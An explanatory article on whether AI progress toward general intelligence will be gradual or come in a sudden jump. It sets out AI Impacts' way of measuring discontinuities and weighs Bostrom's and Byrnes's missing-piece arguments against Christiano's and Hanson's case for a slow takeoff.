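# Whether AI progress is gradual or jumps suddenly once a hard problem is solved

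## What counts as a jump in AI progress

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Some expect AI to improve in steps small enough to follow, while others think a single discovery could improve it a great deal at once. Much forecasting depends on which view is right, because trend extrapolation, which extends a measured curve into the future, works only if the curve continues.

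On one view, general intelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Most of the parts may already be good enough, but one unsolved problem limits the whole system. Until someone solves it, more effort and hardware bring modest gains. Afterwards the other parts become fully useful, and ability rises steeply within a short time. If that is right, past results are little help in predicting when the discovery will come, since the curve of ability looks much the same two years before it as twenty years before it.

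The opposing view is that a slightly worse system will come before each capable one, because many groups work on AI, partial success earns money, and a system that works well with all its improvements usually works tolerably without the latest one. On this view, progress may still be very fast, but careful measurement can show where it is heading, and something almost as good as AGI will be in use before AGI arrives.

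Those who expect gradual progress and those who expect jumps both predict large changes, possibly within a few years, so the speed of events alone cannot show which view is right. A definition of "jump" also has to specify how large the change must be.

### Sizing a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that has collected cases of abrupt technological change as a guide to what AI might do, supplies one. A jump (its own word is "discontinuity") is one advance that lifts a measure far above its past trend, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a worked example. Five years ago the best value of some measure was 600, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is a gain of 200 units, which at the old rate would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed,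 so the jump is 95 years. In general:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

If a field stalls for a century and then makes all the progress expected over that time at once, the subtraction at the end of the formula reduces the jump to zero.

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new point to depart from it. Ten events in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) were both large and robust. By comparison, the ratings of chess programs rose in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. That rise was visible on the chart but fell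 short of the ten-year threshold.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress lets us compare technologies as different as bridges and chess programs, but it also makes the test harder to meet where progress is already fast. On a measure that doubles every year, a ten-year jump means a result about a thousand times above the trend. The records of today's language models go back only to about 2022, so a step worth three or four years would shock everyone who works with them but still not qualify. The ten-year cut-off is more useful for studying the history of technology than for planning in a field that moves this fast.

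AI Impacts excludes jumps that occur only because a measure starts at zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for example, went from zero to one on the first day of production. Since the number had never grown before, that one scooter represented infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. The number of AGI systems will make the same jump if anyone builds one, but this won't show whether the last system before it was nearly as good. A more serious possibility is that the first AGI will start out high on an important measure on which nothing had scored above zero before. AI Impacts replies that a trait able to transform the economy would also affect some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, so one can look for the jump there.

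### Four claims that sound alike

People who call AI progress "sudden" may mean any of four things. The table illustrates each with an invented series of scores on an ability test. For comparison, the ordinary trend starts at 100 points and gains 2 points a year.

| Claim | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step in level | 100 | 102 | 104 | 144 | 146 | 148 |
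| A rise in slope | 100 | 102 | 104 | 110 | 116 | 122 |
| Fast but continuous | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Early arrival | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |

Only the step in level is a jump. The 40 points gained in year 3 would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so progress reached that level 19 years early. It then continued at the old rate.

An acceleration is a rise in slope. From year 3, the series gains 6 points a year instead of 2. Each new value is therefore only two years ahead of what the previous value and the old rate would predict, far short of the ten-year threshold. But the gap from the old trend grows for as long as the faster pace lasts, so over a decade or two an acceleration can matter far more than a jump.

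The doubling series moves faster than either of these, but anyone who has seen 100, 200 and 400 can predict that 800 comes next. A forecaster could be overwhelmed by the speed of such a process and still have no grounds for calling it discontinuous.

AI can reach a given level early without a jump in progress. Suppose a job needs a score of 110. The ordinary trend gets there in year 5, while the series in the last row, which climbs at the same rate from a higher start, gets there in year 2. AI will also be ready for the job earlier than expected if the job turns out to need a lower score than people had supposed. A jump can also come late, as it would if AGI depended on a missing piece that took sixty years to find.

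### Scores and pass marks

An underlying measure of AI progress is a graded score of ability, while a threshold measure is a pass-or-fail result, such as solving a task or beating the world champion. Much confusion about jumps comes from reading threshold measures as if they were underlying measures.

Chess has an unusually good underlying measure in the Elo rating, a scale on which only the gap between two players counts. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

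E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, two equally rated chess players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 rating points raises that to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. Suppose a program starts 400 points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year. Its expected score is 0.09 at the start, 0.24 after four years, 0.5 after eight and 0.76 after twelve. The program improves steadily throughout, but the answer to "has a machine beaten the champion in a match?" changes from no to yes in a single day, as it did when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

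AGI, as defined above, is also a pass mark, set at "nearly all cognitive work". A system that improves smoothly will still cross that threshold on some particular day, so a sudden crossing isn't evidence for a missing piece, though a leap in the underlying graded scores would be.

For language models, one candidate for such a score is pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, which produces a base model. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69, compared with about 1.39 if the probability is always 1/4, so lower is better. Many researchers quote perplexity, which is e raised to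 the power of the loss, or 2 and 4 in these examples.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures and argued that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to following AI as a whole. Twelve days later, his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), published that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan cautioned that although loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, it does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it to solve science problems and write code.

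Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, often appears on the same charts, but it is an input to AI systems rather than a measure of their ability. A better algorithm can raise ability with no extra compute, and multiplying a laboratory's compute doesn't always produce a jump in ability.

### Why the same progress can look smooth or sudden

Whether a change counts as a jump depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A chart of loss would show almost no change between the two models. Much of the difference in their scores came from reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss also differed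 little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

The date of the acceleration depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss, however, kept falling slowly through 2024 and 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) dates its acceleration to February 2026, when the yearly fall went from about 0.022 to about 0.156. Even this sevenfold change is an acceleration rather than a jump by AI Impacts' standard. A full year at the new rate equals about seven years at the old one, which puts loss about six years ahead of the old trend.

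Whether an older technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts lists eight measures that a new cotton gin might improve, including the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries. It estimated that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years' progress in pounds cleaned per person per day, but doubted that it was a large jump in reducing cost.

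Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the past trend it is compared with. AI Impacts usually fits a straight line or an exponential curve. By that method, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of more than ten years. A hyperbola, which steepens faster than any exponential, can be fitted to the same data with no jumps of that size. But choosing a hyperbola relies on hindsight, since a shipwright in 1700 would have had no special reason to use one.

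The same ambiguity affects AI data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the data through early 2026 are consistent with either a break or smooth acceleration. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks, a single straight line did best.

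Whether fast progress counts as a jump also depends on which years are treated as normal. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss: the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and part of the later speed was overdue progress.

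Sparse data can make an acceleration look like a jump. If a score rises by 2 points a year for a long time and then by 12 points a year, someone who records it every year sees each new value arrive five years early, which is below the cut-off. Someone who tracks the same score but takes no reading until five fast years have passed finds a gain of 60 points, or 30 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 25 years. AI Impacts suspects a similar problem in its early records of cotton cleaning, where two apparent jumps of more than a thousand years each may only reflect missing data on the progress in between. Dense data can also mislead, and Epoch AI warns that more frequent model releases can by themselves look like faster progress. It repeated its analysis with values filled in for every day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

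Finally, outsiders mostly see what companies choose to release. If a laboratory improves its models every month but releases only one a year, its steady progress will look like a series of jumps to outsiders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got rare inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader, dprkay, redrew the chart in several ways, including one with only public models, and favored the interpretation that progress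 jumped substantially when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

It also matters whether one tracks a single company or the best model from any company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by laboratory and found that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year but a similar one in late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. So each company had sped up once, at different times, and the pace of the best models overall had not doubled twice.

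## The argument that general intelligence stays hard until it is suddenly easy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the missing-piece argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the time needed to build a machine as intelligent as a person may have little to do with the time needed to get from there to something far more intelligent. The work up to human level could take many decades, and the rest a few days. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

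rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula sets the rate of progress equal to optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists improvement. Nobody has units for either, so the formula mainly helps to sort the possible causes of rapid progress into more effort and an easier problem. His clearest example of a problem that becomes easier is an AI project that lacks only one key insight. Its results would be poor for years, but once somebody had the insight, the system could go from below human level to far above it without stopping at the levels in between.

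Bostrom also described how progress could go unnoticed at first. Suppose an AI contains some specialized problem-solvers and one general reasoner, and uses whichever gives the better answer. The specialists score 50 and have stopped improving, while the reasoner starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year. The whole system scores 50 for four years, then 60, then 70. Observers see a standstill followed by fast progress, although the reasoner improved at the same pace throughout. This is an acceleration rather than a jump, and anyone who had tested the reasoner separately would have expected it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, objects that such a case only shows how people could mistake an easy problem for a hard one.

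Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work Bostrom drew on, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that an unsolved problem feels much the same to the people working on it whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

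Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that tools improve. He asked how old the whole field's best work with neural networks had to be before one computer science graduate could now do it in a week. The most common answer was about five years. Researchers on leading projects don't notice this, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one ventured unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another ventured scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%.

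The essay makes a good case against confident predictions that AGI is decades away, but it gives less support to the idea that progress will jump. The tools that Yudkowsky says made the work of 2012 easy by 2017 include faster chips, shared software and half a dozen tricks for training networks, so hard things became easy through many modest improvements. His argument leaves room for a jump mainly because nobody knows how many insights remain, and he expects that researchers still won't know after the next breakthrough.

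Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how AGI might work, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered and that large language models (LLMs) lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. People with this brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

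Byrnes also guesses that once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning that it could work things out better and faster than people in essentially every field. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as predicting that the same step will take millions of person-years. He thinks the change would take at most two calendar years and could happen within a single training run. These are one researcher's guesses, and he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see LLMs as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence.

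### One weak part among five

For a jump of the kind that Bostrom and Byrnes describe, four things have to be true:

1. One piece is missing, and the lack of it holds back the whole system.
2. One idea, or a few in quick succession, will supply it.
3. Everything else is already plentiful, including hardware, data and other skills.
4. Partial solutions are of little use.

A toy model shows how these premises work together. Suppose that a system's ability is the product of five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Four parts stand at 0.95 and one at 0.05:

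0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

Raising the weak part to 0.95 would increase ability 19-fold, to 0.77, while perfecting all four good parts would increase it only to 0.05. The table compares this system with one whose ability is the average of the same five parts.

| Weak part | Ability if the parts multiply | Ability if the parts average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
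| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

If a system's ability is the average of its parts, solving the hard problem adds less than a quarter to it. Multiplying the parts instead makes the weak one matter a great deal, but ability still jumps only if that part does. If the weak part improves by 0.1 a year, from 0.05 to 0.95 over nine years, ability rises by about 0.08 a year.

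Even a 19-fold leap might not reach the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. The leap would equal about 31 years of progress if ability had been growing by 10% a year, but just over four years if it had been doubling every year.

Multiplication fits a job in which every part must work for the result to be useful, such as running a company alone. Averaging fits a collection of separate jobs better, since a program that plans badly can still translate letters. Most work lies between the two, so the missing piece would probably matter a great deal for some uses of AI and hardly at all for others.

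People can also supply the skill that a machine lacks. If a human manager provides the missing 0.95, the two together already reach 0.77, and the later invention replaces the manager without increasing what gets done. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which won't bring a leap in navigation because human drivers already let computers navigate. This does not work for every skill. A human driver cannot use a computer's speed, so a machine that is much faster than people but cannot steer safely will contribute its speed only once it can.

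### How well the premises hold up

The claim that only one piece is missing conflicts with the usual lists of what AI lacks, which tend to have four or more entries. If two of the five parts in the model stood at 0.05, ability would be 0.002, and fixing one of them would raise it to 0.04. That is another 19-fold rise, but the system would still be nearly useless until the last weak part was fixed. Byrnes avoids the problem by arguing that a single algorithm would supply everything on the list at once, since people get their memory, planning and quick learning from one brain. If so, the separate gaps all have the same cause. The brain shows that one system can have all these abilities, but neuroscientists do not know whether the abilities share a single simple cause.

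A single idea has rarely made possible something valuable that people could have had many years earlier. Byrnes concedes that such cases are rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, and his examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. None of these had thousands of well-paid specialists searching for it beforehand. He also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to prove since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize, and suggests that the proof might be short and elegant.

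Byrnes grants that LLMs may help to find the undiscovered algorithm, if one exists, but he expects them to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine or a programming library. He disagrees with those who think that LLMs rather than people will make the discovery. Even if LLMs did make it, he would still worry mainly about what happens afterwards.

A simple idea can also take a long time to pay off. A commenter replying to Byrnes under *Foom and Doom 1* points out that modern LLMs also have a simple core. A guide of about thirty pages could convey much of it, yet reaching today's systems took many years of research. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of that delay to the time it took to scale up, and notes that a new method would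 not face as long a delay because the computers now exist.

Whether everything else is plentiful depends heavily on what the new method needs. Bostrom imagined a machine with the reading comprehension of a ten-year-old and the speed of a computer, which would read the Library of Congress within weeks and so become superintelligent. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. That is roughly what happened with language models. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of text long before the models could match human experts, so the easy gains from reading were largely used up by the time they could have caused a leap.

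Whether hardware would allow a sudden jump is less certain. Bostrom observed that a program that first runs on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would be much more expensive to scale up. LLMs are the second kind. Byrnes guesses that the undiscovered algorithm he expects could train on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. If he is right, the data centers built for LLMs could run an enormous number of copies almost immediately. But first versions are often inefficient, and if this one is, it will need those data centers to work at all.

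AI Impacts doubts that spare hardware could cause a jump by itself. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines within days, but each copy replaces a player that was almost as good. Easy copying can therefore only enlarge a jump that already exists. Alexander similarly doubts that a new method would cause a jump. He expects companies to turn to one only when LLMs stop improving, and thinks it will most likely start where they left off and improve at the same rate. But his point about waiting computers counts against this, because a better algorithm that gets a whole data center on its first day need not start where the old one stopped.

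Byrnes replies to all arguments of this type that gradual progress requires at least one bottleneck that is slow to remove and that still lets AI become impressive long before it becomes superintelligent. Any one ingredient might be easy to improve, in which case researchers would have improved it already and something else would be holding AI back, but this cannot be true of every ingredient. Byrnes cannot see what the slow bottleneck would be. LLMs have obvious candidates, such as chips, power and training data, but both sides can do little more than guess at the bottlenecks for an algorithm that nobody has found.

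The argument depends most on the assumption that partial solutions are useless, because without it the leap in the toy model spreads out over years. Even with that assumption, value for money may not jump. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the better gun would cost so much more that value for money would not. This reasoning works if money can buy the solution. If the missing piece is an idea that no one knows how to look for, heavy spending may do little to bring it closer, and higher costs would not offset the gain.

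Byrnes gives a reason to expect weak versions of his algorithm to look worthless. An LLM imitates human text, so it becomes useful long before it understands much. A system that learns from scratch lacks this advantage, and even after it can hold a conversation, it will attract little money until it does something that LLMs cannot. The new method would then resemble Bostrom's general reasoner, improving unnoticed while specialists still give better answers. The reply under *Foom and Doom 1* is that practically every method allows some mixture of imitation and trial and error, and that developers could combine the new algorithm with existing LLMs. A half-working version might then improve a product that people already use, which would make the transition slower and more visible. This seems more likely, since companies that have spent heavily on LLMs have good reason to try the combination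 first.

### Apes, brain size and simple inventions

Several arguments for a jump do not depend on any particular missing piece. AI Impacts collected these arguments before today's language models existed. It found none of them convincing but left the question open.

The most common version of this argument starts from human evolution. Little evolutionary time separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans build cities and fly to the moon. A small change in the design of the brain seems to have brought an enormous change in results, and a small change in the design of an AI might do the same. AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard early humans may not have been much better than their relatives. AI researchers, by contrast, aim directly at science, language and engineering. If evolution had selected for those skills,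 AI Impacts suggests, it would probably have produced chimp-sized brains with humanlike but somewhat worse abilities. The success of humans may also owe more to language, which lets each generation keep what earlier ones learned, than to what one person's brain can do alone.

Another version of the argument is that a modest increase in computing power might bring outsized gains near the human level, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. AI Impacts replies that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they got near that level. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power. Davis meant this as a criticism of the idea that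 more intelligence always means more power. But someone who believes in a threshold would also expect a long period of growth with little gain, followed by a sudden payoff, so the observation fits both views.

Brain size is also used to argue that AI will pass through the human range very quickly. Yudkowsky argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds compared with the gap between either of them and a mouse, so an AI that took years to pass mice and chimpanzees might overtake all of humanity within a month. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argues that the evidence from brain size does not straightforwardly support this conclusion, and mentions that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to world champion.

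The argument that intelligence comes from one simple algorithm is closest to Byrnes's position. If intelligence is simple, researchers may find it in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step will be large. People who hold this view note that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Some also suspect that the mental moves needed for the board game Go would be enough for a wide range of intellectual work. AI Impacts replies that inventors have found many simple things before and jumps have still been rare, so simplicity by itself does not make a jump likely. Some proponents think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the algorithm. In that case, the remaining work is mostly supplying hardware, which usually grows steadily.

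A new technology may start at a high level on a quality that nothing had before. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and no one had to build atom-sized airplanes first. The first AGI might likewise start out very capable if general intelligence does not come in weak versions. AI Impacts argues that any important quality will also show up in some broader, older measure. It also argues that weak general intelligence can exist and be useful, because every human is a weak general intelligence compared with an ideal AGI. LLMs are a more recent example. They handle a huge variety of subjects but still fail at things a competent office worker does daily. Byrnes would say that LLMs are a different technology, not an early form of AGI. Even so, the first AGI will enter a world where broad, imperfect AI is already common, so it will have less room to start far above what came before.

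### What people called missing in 2025 and 2026

The candidate that came up most in late 2025 was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that developers were paying companies to build environments in which models could practice using a web browser or preparing a spreadsheet. People, he argued, do not need special training for every program they might use. Either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this preparation pointless, or they would not, and AGI was not close.

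Continual learning, the ability to learn on the job, may arrive gradually. The more a model could learn this way, the less preparation it would need, so the practice environments could slowly lose their value. New releases in 2026 suggest that companies still improve their models mainly by training new versions, though they are weak evidence about the methods laboratories are testing internally. If continual learning arrived in complete form, it would be a good candidate for a jump, because each copy of a model could build on what it had learned the day before.

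Long-term memory is closely related. An LLM can use the text it is given, but its internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation that is no longer in its input. Developers get around this by letting models write notes and search them later. Notes are a poor substitute for the knowledge an employee builds up over several years at a company, but people already find this partial solution useful, and software can store and search more notes as it improves. Memory of this kind fits the idea of gradual improvement better than the idea of a single missing piece.

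AI systems need far more data than people do to learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of nonstop play, and it was only the first stage of training. LLMs are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Improvements in models do not show that the gap has closed, because developers have also kept adding data and compute. An algorithm that learned as quickly as a person could make a large difference where data are scarce, such as within a single company, but it would matter less where developers have already made up for slow learning with more data.

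Planning has changed the most. Critics argued that LLMs could not break a large goal into smaller ones and keep track of them. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without some planning. Byrnes asks for an AI that can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. A day's programming falls far short of that, but planning, at least in software, is no longer the part at 0.05.

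Skeptics about LLMs do not agree on how much has to change. In Alexander's account, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, expects AGI to use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander estimates the wait with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next is

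t / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. These figures are rough because the rule doesn't account for anything specific to AI, but they show that AGI isn't necessarily far off even if it needs an idea that is still missing.

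### The intelligence explosion

AI could also improve extremely fast without a missing piece being found. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, which could then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage quoted by Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the machine that started it "the last invention that man need ever make". In one of Bostrom's examples, ability doubles every 18 months while people do the research. At what he calls the crossover, the AI's contribution catches up with theirs. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Ability accelerates without a step, so careful measurements could show the curve steepening. Garfinkel (2020), in *On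 classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath because either could happen without the other.

How fast such a loop runs depends on how much of the research AI does. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a search engine that becomes 10% faster at a company whose staff spend 0.5% of their time searching. This saves 0.05% of their working hours, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. If the company's products did nearly all of its work, the same 10% would speed up the next improvement by almost 10%. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. The loop plays only a small part in Byrnes's scenario. He thinks that by the time an AI can do excellent research on AI, the missing algorithm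 will already have made it good at everything else, and the loop will only shorten the last stretch.

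## The argument that AI progress will be gradual

Paul Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, made the best-known case for gradual progress in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from fairly useful to far more capable than people. He argues that a somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would affect the world almost as much as a better one. If both are true, the world will have very powerful AI for some time, probably years, before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one.

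Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although it would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He also argued that it would bring large effects sooner, since weaker systems would transform the economy before AGI existed. Yudkowsky objected that these effects would come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than he does.

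### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At about 3% growth a year, output takes roughly 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for earlier periods that would fail a version of the test extended to longer timescales. A period would fail if output doubled during it without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one near miss, world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The case did not strictly count because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

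Christiano's test has a weakness. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can improve steadily and still affect the economy suddenly, because at first it is too small a part of total output to matter. Suppose AI accounts for 0.2 units of a world output of about 100 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output in successive years is then 100, 105, 126 and 309. It more than doubles in the last year, after rising by only about a third over the four years before that, so this world fails the test even though AI output grew at a constant rate. If AI output tripled every year instead, a four-year doubling would come first. The test therefore depends heavily on how fast AI's share of the economy grows, which is different from whether AI's abilities jump.

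### Worse versions, rising budgets and small ideas

The chance to profit makes it more likely that a slightly worse version of an AI system will already be in use when a better one arrives. Christiano argued that if a developer could raise $10 billion to train an AI able to take over most of the economy, someone else could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one able to transform a large part of it, and collected the profits in the meantime. The same goes for AI that improves itself. Before a system that could make itself vastly more capable in a day, there should be one that would take a month to do so, and before that one that would take years.

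Yudkowsky answered that a precursor can contain nearly all the ideas and have almost none of the effect. The year before Bitcoin, no currency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their first successful airplane. Christiano replied that such inventions start out too weak to matter much. The first airplanes were poor transport, and by the time aviation was important, many people were improving it in small steps. This is a good answer about economic value, but it leaves open whether the first working version of something as useful as general intelligence would also be weak.

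Heavy spending can also offset a large gain, as with the gun that AI Impacts imagines becoming a hundred times more useful above 500 meters per second. To use invented prices, suppose an ordinary gun shoots at 100 meters per second, costs $50 and is worth $100 to its buyer, or $2 of value per dollar. The fast gun is worth $10,000, so makers can sell it as better value than the ordinary gun once it costs less than $5,000. Just below that price, the buyer still gets only about $2 of value per dollar, because the fast gun costs nearly a hundred times as much. If the cost later falls to $2,500 and then to $1,250, value per dollar rises to $4 and then $8.

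AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and does not know how much evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, though, because they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The argument also applies only if people can see in advance how valuable solving the problem would be.

Christiano used the same reasoning to predict that jumps would be most common where few people have worked, because a large team can arrive with far more money and quickly make improvements that small groups could not afford. He explained the rapid progress of DeepMind's Go program this way. Such a leap is much harder in an industry where several companies already spend all they can. He conceded that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

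Another reason to expect gradual progress is that ability may be the sum of many small ideas, so that luck averages out. If a field finds about four equally useful ideas a year, arriving at random, its yearly progress will typically vary by half the average. With a hundred such ideas a year, the variation falls to a tenth. Christiano thought that AI had already become this kind of field. He estimated that even the transformer improved on a well-tuned version of the design it replaced by only about as much as tripling the compute would, though Yudkowsky doubted the figure. The averaging works only if the ideas are of similar size. A single idea worth more than the other ninety-nine together would still cause a jump, and people who believe in a missing piece expect such an idea.

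The economist Robin Hanson had made a broader version of this argument in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, who thought that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson replied that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge and many specialized tools. He argued that no single project could produce all of these, and that projects would trade what they made or see others copy it, so AI would improve along with the whole economy. He still expected growth to accelerate, possibly dramatically, but without any single system jumping ahead. World output had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen or so under industry, and another speed-up of that size could make it double within weeks or months.

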